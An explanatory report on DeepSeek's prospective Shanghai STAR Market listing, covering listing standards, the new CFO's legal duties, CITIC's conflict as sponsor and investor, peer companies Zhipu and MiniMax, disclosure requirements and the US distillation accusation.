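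The exchange is likely to ask about the partnerships through which most investors own their shares. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* lists some of the questions: how stakes in the partnerships correspond to ordinary shares, who counts as a direct shareholder, and whether Tencent or CATL can sell freely after a listing. It also argues that Liang's large stake is a disadvantage and that he will have to give up some control.

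The questions are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Many Chinese listed companies have shareholders that are partnerships, which sell the listed shares for their members. The rules also set no upper limit on a founder's stake, as long as the public holds the required minimum. Liang's vetting of the people behind each investing fund should help, because regulators want to know who ultimately owns an applicant's shares.

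Once the CSRC registers the sale, the company has a year to carry it out. The company and its underwriters meet fund managers and insurers, then use their bids to set the share price. At those meetings, the company's managers may discuss only what the prospectus and other public documents contain. This step is the closest to Yan's old job, though as an investor he could ask for private figures.

### Which rules let in a company that loses money?

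The STAR Market has five alternative sets of financial conditions, and a loss-making company can use several of them. The fifth set has no minimum for profit or revenue. According to Shen in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, it requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, products with official approval, and a large potential market. DeepSeek's valuation is about 150 times the minimum market value.

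The exchange introduced this fifth standard in 2019 with drug developers in mind, since they spend years on research before they sell anything. The 21st Century Business Herald reported that all 20 companies that had listed under it by mid-2025 were drug developers. The CSRC opened it to AI companies in principle in June 2025, but they had no equivalent of a clinical trial to show that their products were progressing.

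The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set*, dated 17 June 2026, requires a model developer to have at least one large model already on the market and in large-scale use. The exchange sees this as evidence that the product can support a business. The full text from the exchange (上海证券交易所) allows applicants to support the claim with user numbers, recent model usage and download rankings. Download rankings suit DeepSeek particularly well because it gives its models away.

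| Condition in the June measure | Does DeepSeek meet it? |
|---|---|
| The main business is developing large models, or providing model services or applications | Yes |
| A clear technical lead, major research results, or a leading role in a national AI project | Probably |
| At least one model in large-scale use | Yes, with about 129 million monthly app users in June |
| Government approvals and filings for public services | Probably, since its chatbot operates openly in China |
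| A leading position in the industry, which the market recognises | Probably |
| A clear target market with room to grow | Probably |
| A definite plan for making money | Doubtful |
| Compliance with rules on security, data, privacy, intellectual property and content | Unclear |

DeepSeek's weakest point is its plan for making money. An applicant's commercial prospects must not be so poor that they threaten its survival. DeepSeek has enough money to last for years and its revenue is rising, so it should pass that test. But the measure also requires definite commercial arrangements, and DeepSeek's managers told prospective investors in July that they would concentrate on frontier research, according to 钛媒体. Yan would need to produce a plan for the API business with prices, expected volumes and costs.

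Compliance is hard to judge from outside. It covers a company's training data and, for business abroad, the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders. DeepSeek has users around the world, and in January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Yan's department could estimate the cost of such disputes, but lawyers and engineers would have to do most of the compliance work.

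钛媒体's article also suggests that DeepSeek probably held its second round to bring in more state funds and so suit the June measure. The measure does not mention state shareholders. In its drafting note, 上海证券交易所 gives weight to investment from experienced professional institutions, and several of these had already invested in DeepSeek in the first round.

### Does DeepSeek need the June measure?

DeepSeek may not need to list under the fifth standard if it waits for its 2026 accounts. The measure, which the article in 钛媒体 calls tailor-made for DeepSeek, applies only to companies that use that standard. The fourth standard accepts a loss-making company with an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in its latest financial year. DeepSeek reportedly took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

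If DeepSeek applied at the end of 2026, its application would be based on its accounts for 2025, when revenue was only about 48 million yuan. It would therefore have to use the fifth standard and meet every condition in the table above. If it applied a few months later, it could use the fourth standard. The exchange would still ask how it planned to make money, but a definite commercial plan would no longer be a separate requirement.

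Waiting would also let DeepSeek show investors at least a full quarter of results at the higher prices it introduced in August. If those prices brought in as much as the September run rate implies, the full-year accounts would look much stronger than the seven-month figures. This is a good reason to apply in 2027 even if the paperwork is ready earlier.

### Accounts, controls and High-Flyer

An applicant needs three years of accounts with a clean opinion from an outside auditor, plus a clean opinion on its internal controls. DeepSeek had barely any finance department in 2025, so the older accounts could be harder to produce than the new ones. Yan's staff would have to find contracts, bank records and payrolls from years when the same man ran and funded DeepSeek.

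High-Flyer is a related party in accounting terms, because Liang controls both it and DeepSeek. The auditors will want to know what the fund gave DeepSeek and on what terms, including whether it lent the money or gave it, which company owns the older chips, and whether DeepSeek paid to use them.

If High-Flyer gave DeepSeek free computing, DeepSeek's early losses may look smaller than they were. For example, if the fund let DeepSeek use machines that would have cost 100 million yuan to rent, DeepSeek might have to record that amount as both a cost and a contribution from its owner. Its reported loss would rise by 100 million yuan, but its cash would be unchanged. Knowing whether the computing was free would also help show how much DeepSeek's research cost before 2026.

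The 2023 rules also require an applicant's assets, staff and finances to be independent of its controlling owner. A senior manager of DeepSeek could sit on the board of another company Liang controls but could not hold an executive job there. DeepSeek's finance staff could not also work for High-Flyer. If High-Flyer's accountants handled DeepSeek's money before Yan arrived, as seems likely, they would have to choose one employer. Yan needs separate bank accounts, payment approvals and an accounting system for DeepSeek, all in use long enough for an auditor to test them.

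Internal controls are mostly routine procedures. For example, one employee orders equipment, another confirms that it arrived and a third approves the payment, so that no one can invent a purchase alone. At DeepSeek, the most important controls will cover chips and data centres, where it spends the most cash. An auditor would want to match the payments to machines DeepSeek has received, or to a supplier's obligation to deliver them.

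Under the CSRC's *监管规则适用指引——发行类第10号*, the prospectus must also open with a statement to investors on the purpose of the listing, the company's governance, why it needs the funds and how it plans to use them. The controlling owner or the chair signs this statement, and it may not use promotional language.

That could be awkward for a company that has just raised 156.5 billion yuan privately. Liang wants to offer researchers better share incentives, which explains why DeepSeek wants tradable shares but not why it needs another 67 billion yuan. Yan would have to provide a spending plan that justifies the sum and is detailed enough for the exchange to check. The data centre in Inner Mongolia is an obvious item to include.

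### What is Yan legally responsible for?

Three people normally sign a Chinese company's accounts: its legal representative, the executive in charge of accounting and the head of the accounting department. As CFO, Yan would ordinarily be the executive in charge. The Accounting Law requires the head of the department to have an accountant's professional title or three years of accounting experience. Yan has no known accounting experience, so DeepSeek would need someone else to head the department.

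All directors and senior managers must also sign the prospectus. They make a similar promise in the listing announcement, which the company publishes just before trading starts. Under the rules from 上海证券交易所 (2025), they guarantee that the announcement's contents are true, accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for them.

If a prospectus contains a serious falsehood, the Securities Law provides for several kinds of penalty:

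- The CSRC can fine the company between 10% and 100% of the money it raised, or between 2 million and 20 million yuan if it has not yet sold the shares.
- The CSRC can fine each person directly responsible between 1 million and 10 million yuan, and can ban them from the securities industry and from running listed companies.
- Investors can sue for their losses. Directors and senior managers are liable together with the company unless they prove that they were not at fault.
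- Under the Criminal Law, fraudulent issuance of shares can bring a prison sentence of up to five years, or longer in especially serious cases.

On an offering of 67 billion yuan, the company's fine alone would be at least 6.7 billion. Civil liability is the greater financial danger for an individual because it depends on investors' losses and has no fixed maximum. Zeda, a software company that had faked figures in its prospectus for Shanghai's STAR Market, lost its listing in 2023, and a settlement that year gave 7,195 investors about 285 million yuan.

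An honest mistake does not automatically make a finance chief liable. Yan would have a much stronger defence if he could show that he had questioned doubtful figures, kept records of the answers and relied on competent auditors. He could hardly plead inexperience, because he would have signed as the person in charge.

The law also gives Yan some protection if he disagrees with Liang. A senior manager who cannot vouch for a prospectus or periodic report can object in writing and give reasons, which the company must publish. If it refuses, the manager can apply to disclose them directly. Few executives would want to publicly contradict the founder who hired them, but the possibility gives Yan some bargaining power in private.

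These duties continue after the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's conduct rules, revised in April (上海证券交易所, 2026), have separate sections on preventing accounting fraud and on stopping owners from taking company money. They also include a declaration for senior managers to sign.

### Does a new CFO break the rule on stable management?

The 2023 rules require that a STAR Market applicant's directors and senior managers have had no "major adverse change" in the past two years. Yan arrived in September 2026, well within that period whichever month DeepSeek applies, but the appointment probably doesn't breach the rule.

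The test concerns harm to the business, though, and nobody left to make room for Yan. The exchange explained in 2019 guidance that it looks at how many people have changed and whether departures hurt the company. Under the same guidance, newcomers are in principle harmless if an existing shareholder appointed them or the company promoted them from within. Neither applies to Yan, so DeepSeek would have to explain the appointment. That should be easy, because the company had no CFO and hired one before going public.

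If Yan left during the review, DeepSeek would lose the person who had signed its accounts, and the exchange would want to know why he left.

A STAR Market applicant must also show that its core technical staff are stable and have had no major adverse change in two years. The researchers who have left DeepSeek may matter more under this rule. The company has some freedom in choosing who counts as core staff, but it could not plausibly leave out someone who had led work on an important model. The rule gives Liang another reason to improve share incentives before he applies.

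### CITIC Securities' double role

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing and is also one of its largest outside investors. A wholly owned CITIC Securities subsidiary holds 7.6522% of the second-round vehicle, or about 1.321% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *9家券商入局DeepSeek，中信证券成行业最大“赢家”* (2026). At the round's price, that stake cost about 8 billion yuan.

The STAR Market requires sponsors to invest in the companies they list. A subsidiary of the sponsor must buy 2% to 5% of the shares on offer and keep them for two years, so that the sponsor loses money if it brings a bad company to market. Zhipu hopes to raise 15 billion yuan there, so its sponsor would have to buy 300 million to 750 million yuan of shares. CITIC's existing stake is more than ten times as large, and it bought the shares before the public could.

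The stake gives CITIC a strong interest in a successful listing at a high price. If DeepSeek's value rose by 10%, CITIC's holding would gain about 0.8 billion yuan. An illustrative 1% fee on a 67-billion-yuan offering would bring in 0.67 billion yuan. Yet the sponsor is supposed to tell the exchange if the company isn't ready. Under the June measure, it must also check the applicant's claims about its technology, customers and commercial plans, and give its own opinion on each.

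In a research note quoted by 财联社 on 10 September, CITIC's analysts praised DeepSeek as an idealistic company that had repeatedly proved itself in its models and technology. Investors should give such praise little weight, even though securities firms have to keep research separate from their work for companies.

The CSRC's 2023 rules for sponsors allow a sponsor to own shares in an applicant, but it must review the conflict of interest, produce a compliance opinion and disclose the holding. If disclosure is not enough, an unrelated firm must join as the lead sponsor. Regulators have used 7% of the applicant's shares as the threshold for requiring this, and CITIC holds less than 1.4%. The 7.6522% in several headlines is a share of the vehicle rather than of the applicant, so it does not cross the limit.

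The timing of the purchase could cause more trouble than the size of the stake. Industry rules from 2016 bar a securities firm's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the firm has signed an agreement to prepare the company's listing or has actually started that work, whichever comes first. CITIC was already doing due diligence on 9 September, and its subsidiary appeared in the register on 17 November.

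CITIC may still have complied with the rule. The subsidiary may have committed its money before the listing work began, since DeepSeek had planned to sign with investors in late August. The industry association may also have relaxed the rule since 2016. But the exchange is likely to ask for the dates, and Yan should have the documents ready.

If DeepSeek wanted a second sponsor, it would have fewer firms than usual to choose from, because at least nine securities firms have invested in the second round. They include CICC and China Securities (中信建投), two of China's largest investment banks. Guotai Haitong, which tutored Zhipu, is not among the nine named. Adding an unrelated firm like this would cost DeepSeek little and make the sponsors' opinion more believable.

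### How far have Zhipu and MiniMax got?

Zhipu had finished its tutoring by the summer of 2026. It began in April 2025, before its listing in Hong Kong, and the main dates since then are:

- **1 June 2026:** Zhipu announced that its board had approved a STAR Market offering.
- **17 June:** The CSRC's website showed that its tutoring had reached the acceptance stage.
- **22 June:** Its shareholders approved the plan.
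- **7 July:** Zhipu denied reports that it had withdrawn, and said its tutoring was complete.

The first two dates come from 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) and the others from 魏's *撤回A股上市辅导备案？* (2026). Zhipu also called the withdrawal reports malicious hype and promised to announce any major progress. Its next step was to apply to the exchange.

Tutoring therefore took Zhipu about 14 months, far longer than the three-month minimum. Zhipu was also listing in Hong Kong during that time and added a second securities firm, so DeepSeek could well be quicker. But Zhipu had already produced audited accounts and a prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, an advantage DeepSeek lacks.

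Zhipu completed pre-listing tutoring despite its losses. In 2025 it lost 4.7 billion yuan, about five times DeepSeek's reported loss for that year, on revenue of 724 million yuan. It plans to spend 12 billion of the 15 billion yuan on its general-purpose models, 2 billion on its platform for business customers and 1 billion on everyday needs. DeepSeek would have to publish a similar breakdown.

Zhipu's Hong Kong listing also makes it less dependent on Shanghai. In July, it sold new shares in Hong Kong for about HK$31.4 billion, nearly twice the amount it wants to raise on the STAR Market, and received the money within days of announcing the sale. DeepSeek, which is not listed anywhere, took about four months to complete its second private funding round.

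MiniMax is also pursuing a STAR Market listing, as 金融界 reported in September, but how far it has got is unclear.

### Can DeepSeek list in 2027?

The 2027 target dates from mid-July, when Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was talking to accounting and banking advisers and might apply before the end of the year. Bloomberg's sources said the timetable could change, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026). 钛媒体 reported that DeepSeek wanted to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the reports were ready.

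On 9 September, 腾讯科技 relayed a foreign report in which two people expected DeepSeek to apply to list before the end of the year. 腾讯科技's own sources said DeepSeek had talked to several leading securities firms, including CITIC, about pre-listing tutoring. The same day, however, a source told 21st Century Business Herald, as cited by 金融界, that tutoring had not begun and that the size and timetable of the offering were still undecided.

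An application in 2026 now looks unlikely. Tutoring must last at least three months, so DeepSeek would have had to register it by the end of September, a few weeks after that report, and the local regulator would have had to accept the results almost immediately. It is unclear whether DeepSeek and CITIC have signed an agreement since. The register suggests that DeepSeek had not converted to a joint-stock company by 17 November, because its capital was still 19.9187 million yuan, an irregular sum below the minimum for a listing.

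A listing in 2027 is still realistic, as the Shanghai exchange can move quickly. It accepted an application from Moore Threads, a loss-making Chinese chip designer, on 30 June 2025, and its listing committee approved the application on 26 September. The CSRC registered the sale on 30 October, and trading began on 5 December, 158 days after the exchange accepted the application.

If DeepSeek registers its tutoring in mid-December 2026, the minimum period would end in mid-March. The local regulator could finish its checks by mid-April, and DeepSeek could apply in late April. If it then moved at Moore Threads' pace, DeepSeek's shares would start trading around the beginning of October 2027. DeepSeek could begin tutoring as late as mid-March 2027 and still list that year, but it would have no time to deal with a difficult round of questions or a problem in the accounts.

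Audited accounts in a prospectus are valid for six months after the period they cover, and a company can extend this by up to three months. Accounts to 31 December 2026 would expire on 30 June 2027, or on 30 September with the extension. If the listing slipped into October, Yan's department would have to close the books for the first half of 2027 and have them audited while still answering the exchange's questions about the earlier years.

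## Would a listing change DeepSeek's priorities and what it discloses?

The usual prediction is that outside money and a listing will shift DeepSeek's focus from long-term research towards revenue. Reuters, in a story published by AsiaOne, described Yan's appointment as a significant step from a research-focused lab to a more conventional corporate structure. That step concerns how DeepSeek is organised, and the company could take it without changing what its researchers work on.

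ifeng Tech went further in September. AGI gets more expensive every year, it argued, so DeepSeek will need the stock market's money, and the stock market will want a commercial story in return. Yicai wrote in November that DeepSeek now has to deal with its investors' commercial expectations.

### The September product changes

ifeng Tech's evidence was mostly a burst of work on the chatbot. DeepSeek rebuilt its web page around one large text box, merged three modes into one and began testing spoken conversation, with a choice of four voices. All 150 jobs it advertised that month were in engineering and none in AI research. It also had a reason to worry about its users, whose number fell from about 129 million in June to 94 million in July.

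These changes suggest that DeepSeek wants more users, but not necessarily more revenue, since each new user of the free chatbot adds to its costs. ifeng Tech also gives a research motive. An industry source told it that AI companies train on mostly the same public text, and that the difference between them comes from the remaining 20% or so, which records what worked and failed for real users. Labs need such records to build agents, and the 150 jobs were all in DeepSeek's agent-software team.

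### Watermelons and sesame seeds

People usually answer ifeng Tech's argument by quoting Liang, who said that there are watermelons further on and that what lies in front may all be sesame seeds. He was explaining why DeepSeek had not competed with ByteDance for chatbot users in 2025.

Liang was speaking to investors, though some accounts describe this as a talk to staff. Li and Wen (2026) obtained a transcript of the meeting for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes the text as a 42-page machine transcription that does not identify the speakers, and could find no public recording. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Its general argument is probably reliable, but individual numbers may be wrong.

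The meeting took place in May, before the first round closed. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin, 2026) placed it in July, during the second round. The earlier date helps Liang's case, because it means he set out his priorities before any outsider had put in any money. Yao also cites a Bloomberg Law report from 22 May that DeepSeek's managers were telling prospective investors that breakthrough research would come before short-term commercialisation, so anyone who wanted quick profits could have stayed out.

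Liang said DeepSeek had always been commercialising but did not treat this as its goal, according to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of his remarks by the media account elsewhere. He said a few people could run the API without sales staff or customer service. In Li and Wen's version, he thought pure research and the capital markets could be balanced, and that selling API access might be enough to support a listed company if the technology stopped improving.

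One of his forecasts now looks too optimistic. According to Huxiu's summary of the transcript, he expected annualised revenue of US$1 billion to cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research, and make its cash flow positive. By September he was claiming that revenue had reached that rate, but it was little more than a third of what DeepSeek had been spending on infrastructure alone. DeepSeek can put research first for as long as it has investors' money to spend, but its revenue does not cover research at this scale.

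### The August price rise

DeepSeek's prices are better evidence of a change in priorities than its chatbot is. In May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek set its API prices so that new servers would pay for themselves in ten months. Over a five-year life, the servers would bring in about six times what they cost. He called this a reasonable profit but not the maximum, because doubling the price would barely reduce usage.

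Three months later, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's output price to between 2.25 and 4.5 times its old level. If costs and usage had stayed the same and input prices had risen by the same multiple, new servers would have earned back their cost in roughly two to four and a half months. In September, ifeng Tech still described the ten-month rule as current, which could be true only if costs had also risen steeply or the servers were used much less.

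Charging more at busy times looks like a move towards revenue, and DeepSeek did it while selling shares. But chips were getting more expensive, and peak pricing is a normal way to ration scarce computers. If DeepSeek only wanted money, it could raise the price at all hours.

Higher prices could also affect whether DeepSeek keeps giving its models away. Liang said open release did no harm to the business as long as DeepSeek kept its profit limited. Other companies can run the same models, but their costs are higher, so at the ten-month price they could not make money by competing. He accepted that this would change if DeepSeek wanted far larger profits. Suppose DeepSeek can answer a request for 1 yuan and another company needs 3. If DeepSeek charges 2 yuan, the other company would lose money by matching the price. If DeepSeek charges 5, the other company can undercut it using DeepSeek's own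 model, which gives DeepSeek a reason not to release the next one.

Liang said in May that the models DeepSeek gives away are the same ones it runs itself, and ifeng Tech reported in September that the company was still committed to open release. Keeping its best model private, or releasing it months late, would be a clearer sign of commercial pressure than a voice feature.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax did after listing

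Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they offer limited evidence of how a listing might affect DeepSeek. In February, Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%. That month, both companies continued to release new models for anyone to download, Zhipu with GLM-5 and MiniMax with M2.5. However, these releases came only about a month after the listings, and both companies had probably planned them before then.

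Liang said in May that Zhipu's open release felt forced, whereas DeepSeek released its models openly because it wanted to. If he is right, Zhipu would stop releasing models openly once it no longer needed the publicity. His claim deserves some scepticism because he was describing a competitor to prospective investors.

Zhipu spent about 3.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than four times its revenue. That was before it listed, but it still plans to spend most of the money from its Shanghai offering on general-purpose models. So far, Zhipu has raised more money for research by listing and has not had to choose between research and profit. Investors might be less patient after a few years of losses.

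The price rises do not show much about the effect of a listing, because DeepSeek raised its own prices by far more while it was still private. MiniMax's response when DeepSeek's revenue figure leaked is more suggestive. It published a new revenue figure of its own overnight, as companies do when they have a share price to protect.

### Can shareholders press a founder who has the votes?

Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek's votes, so investors cannot replace him or order him to build a shopping app. An IPO would do little to change this, though the share price could still affect him through his staff.

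At the May meeting, Liang said the only thing he could not give up was a stable team. He called losing people a very large risk, which the first funding round had reduced. He reportedly wants a listing to help keep the team together, by giving researchers shares they can sell. But once a large part of their pay depends on the share price, a bad quarter makes them easier to hire away. Liang said the staff had cheered when DeepSeek cut API prices. After a listing, such cuts would reduce reported revenue and might reduce the value of the staff's shares.

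He also said that the first few dozen employees never thought about a listing and would not have joined if they had. The several hundred people DeepSeek is now recruiting know about the IPO plans. Some will have joined for the shares, and they may care more about revenue than the earlier hires.

The pressure is therefore real but indirect, and Liang can resist it for longer than most founders could. In September, he said more than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power went into training new models. If that share fell while revenue rose, the prediction that a listing would change DeepSeek's priorities would be much more plausible.

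### What would a prospectus reveal?

A listing is more certain to change what DeepSeek discloses than to change its priorities. A STAR Market applicant must publish its audited accounts and a description of its business, owners and risks.

| Subject | What outsiders know now | What a prospectus would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leaked figures and press reports | Value of equipment, largest suppliers, rental commitments |
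| Customers | Nearly all revenue comes from the API | The five largest customers' share of sales; sales by region |
| High-Flyer | It paid for DeepSeek until 2026 | Amounts and terms of dealings between the two companies |
| Research | Liang's remarks on computing power | Three years of research spending and the main projects |
| Legal risks | Accusations and press reports | Major lawsuits, penalties and disputes over technology |

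Little is public about DeepSeek's chips. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, along with 16,000 Huawei 950 cards, though it is unclear whether DeepSeek had received the cards. Liang also said that training a model the size of the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. He told investors that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, but its reported infrastructure spending in 2026 included rented servers. Audited accounts would show how much it rents.

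Zhipu and MiniMax had to answer similar questions in Hong Kong. Zhipu disclosed that about 85% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems, and that its five largest customers provided about 45%. Around 70% of its research spending that year went on computing. MiniMax disclosed that it earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. Investors can use such figures to judge how exposed a company is to one customer or one foreign government, but nobody outside DeepSeek can currently judge this for DeepSeek.

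The two prospectuses discuss AI safety mostly as a source of risks to the business. Models may produce false, biased or harmful output, people may misuse them, and regulators may react. DeepSeek would need to discuss the same risks. It would also need to discuss its inability to recall a model that people have already downloaded, a risk that matters more for a company that gives away its best models.

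### American restrictions

Zhipu also had to explain its place on the US Entity List, to which it was added in January 2025. American suppliers need a licence, which is usually hard to get, to sell to companies on the list. Zhipu told investors that being on it had not materially affected its business.

DeepSeek is not on the list. A US committee approved adding it and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to the Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also alleged that it had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

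In a prospectus, DeepSeek would have to describe a listing as a risk that could become real at any time, since the committee has already completed its part of the process. It would also need to say whether it depends on computers abroad. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling AI chips to third-party data centres overseas in November 2026, and five more countries now need licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider effort by the US government and American AI companies to close off methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. How far this affects DeepSeek depends on where its rented servers are.

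### What could DeepSeek leave out?

Chinese rules let a company applying to list ask to omit state secrets, as well as commercial secrets whose publication would seriously harm the company. It must justify each omission, and its sponsor and lawyers must check the reasons. Chinese chip companies facing American sanctions have used these rules to replace the names of suppliers or customers with codes.

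DeepSeek would probably do the same for chips. Readers might learn that "Supplier A" provided 40% of its purchases, but not who Supplier A was or which chips it sold. Hiding the total would be much harder, because investors could not value the company without it.

Some dealings with investors could also be left out of the section on related parties. Under the exchange's rules, an outside company normally becomes a related party once it holds 5% of the shares, directly or indirectly. Tencent has about 4% of DeepSeek and China Mobile about 1.3%, so neither would normally count, though High-Flyer would. If Tencent or China Mobile bought a lot of API access, DeepSeek might disclose the sale only if the buyer was one of its five largest customers or the exchange asked about it.

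### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common, and a company may freely use it on its own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distil their models to build competing ones.

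The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies supposedly avoided regional bans by going through resellers known as "transfer stations" and by sharing subscriptions between developers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of training V3 and R1 on this data, and call its $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

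Some of the dates in the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Three of those, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September 2025, after the stated period had ended. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek's lawyers would point out these errors, although the errors do not show that the company is innocent.

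DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the accusation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its researchers had answered an earlier version in 2025, in material published with their R1 paper in *Nature*. They denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said its base model had learned from web pages, which may have contained text written by other AI systems.

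China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September, in a statement carried by the state news agency Xinhua, that the charge had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and objected to the regional limits in American companies' terms of use. It said China would take countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The ministry had made much the same argument in July, when American officials first threatened sanctions. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

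### How would DeepSeek have to treat it?

The ministry's reply would not be enough for a prospectus, because it defends distillation in general and investors would need to know what DeepSeek did. The agencies' document is a warning to American companies, not a lawsuit or a fine, so DeepSeek could describe it as a risk and state its own position. But Yan and the other managers would have to guarantee that what the prospectus said was true. A flat denial that later proved false could harm them far more than a careful description of how DeepSeek gathers training data.

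The accusation could matter to the application because an applicant must have no major dispute over the ownership of its core technology. If DeepSeek uses the fifth listing standard, it must also show that it complies with intellectual-property rules. A Chinese exchange is unlikely to reject a company because of an American accusation that the Chinese government has publicly dismissed, but it could still ask the sponsor how it checked the training data.

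Yan would handle the financial consequences. A company records a liability if it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. If payment is only possible, it normally describes the matter in the notes to the accounts. With no claim for damages reported, DeepSeek would have little to record yet. It may face a larger cost if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. The agencies say distillation saved the Chinese companies time and money. If that is true of DeepSeek, its research would become more expensive without it, and Yan's spending plan would have to allow for this.

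MiniMax had to disclose a serious intellectual-property dispute to investors before it listed in Hong Kong. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it in California in September 2025 for using their characters in its video generator. Zhipu and MiniMax are also among the six companies the agencies accused. If Zhipu applies in Shanghai before DeepSeek does, as seems likely, DeepSeek's lawyers will be able to see which answers the exchange accepted.

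### Can state-linked shareholders influence DeepSeek?

State-linked investors hold less than 5% of DeepSeek, mostly through a vehicle that, as Guo reported, gives them no votes. The National AI Industry Investment Fund owns its small stake directly, so unlike those who invested through the vehicle, it can ask to inspect DeepSeek's accounting books. Chinese law gives this right to any direct shareholder in a limited liability company. DeepSeek's conversion to a joint-stock company would end that right for the fund, because the law then requires a shareholder to have held 3% of the shares for at least 180 days. The fund may have negotiated additional rights. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. No outlet has reported a similar arrangement at DeepSeek, but a prospectus would have to disclose one if it existed.

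The telecom operators could have more influence as business partners than as shareholders. Yicai notes that China Mobile and China Telecom connect cloud services with business customers, so they could sell DeepSeek's models to companies that DeepSeek has no sales staff to reach. If they provided a large part of its revenue, DeepSeek would have to listen to what they wanted, even if they owned no shares.

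The Chinese government has stronger means of influence than owning shares. It approves public chatbots, decides whether DeepSeek may list and can change the rules under which the company operates. State investors would add little to this power, but they could worsen DeepSeek's standing in Washington. American officials already claim that DeepSeek works with the Chinese state, and a public list of state-linked shareholders would give them something to cite, even if those shareholders never voted.
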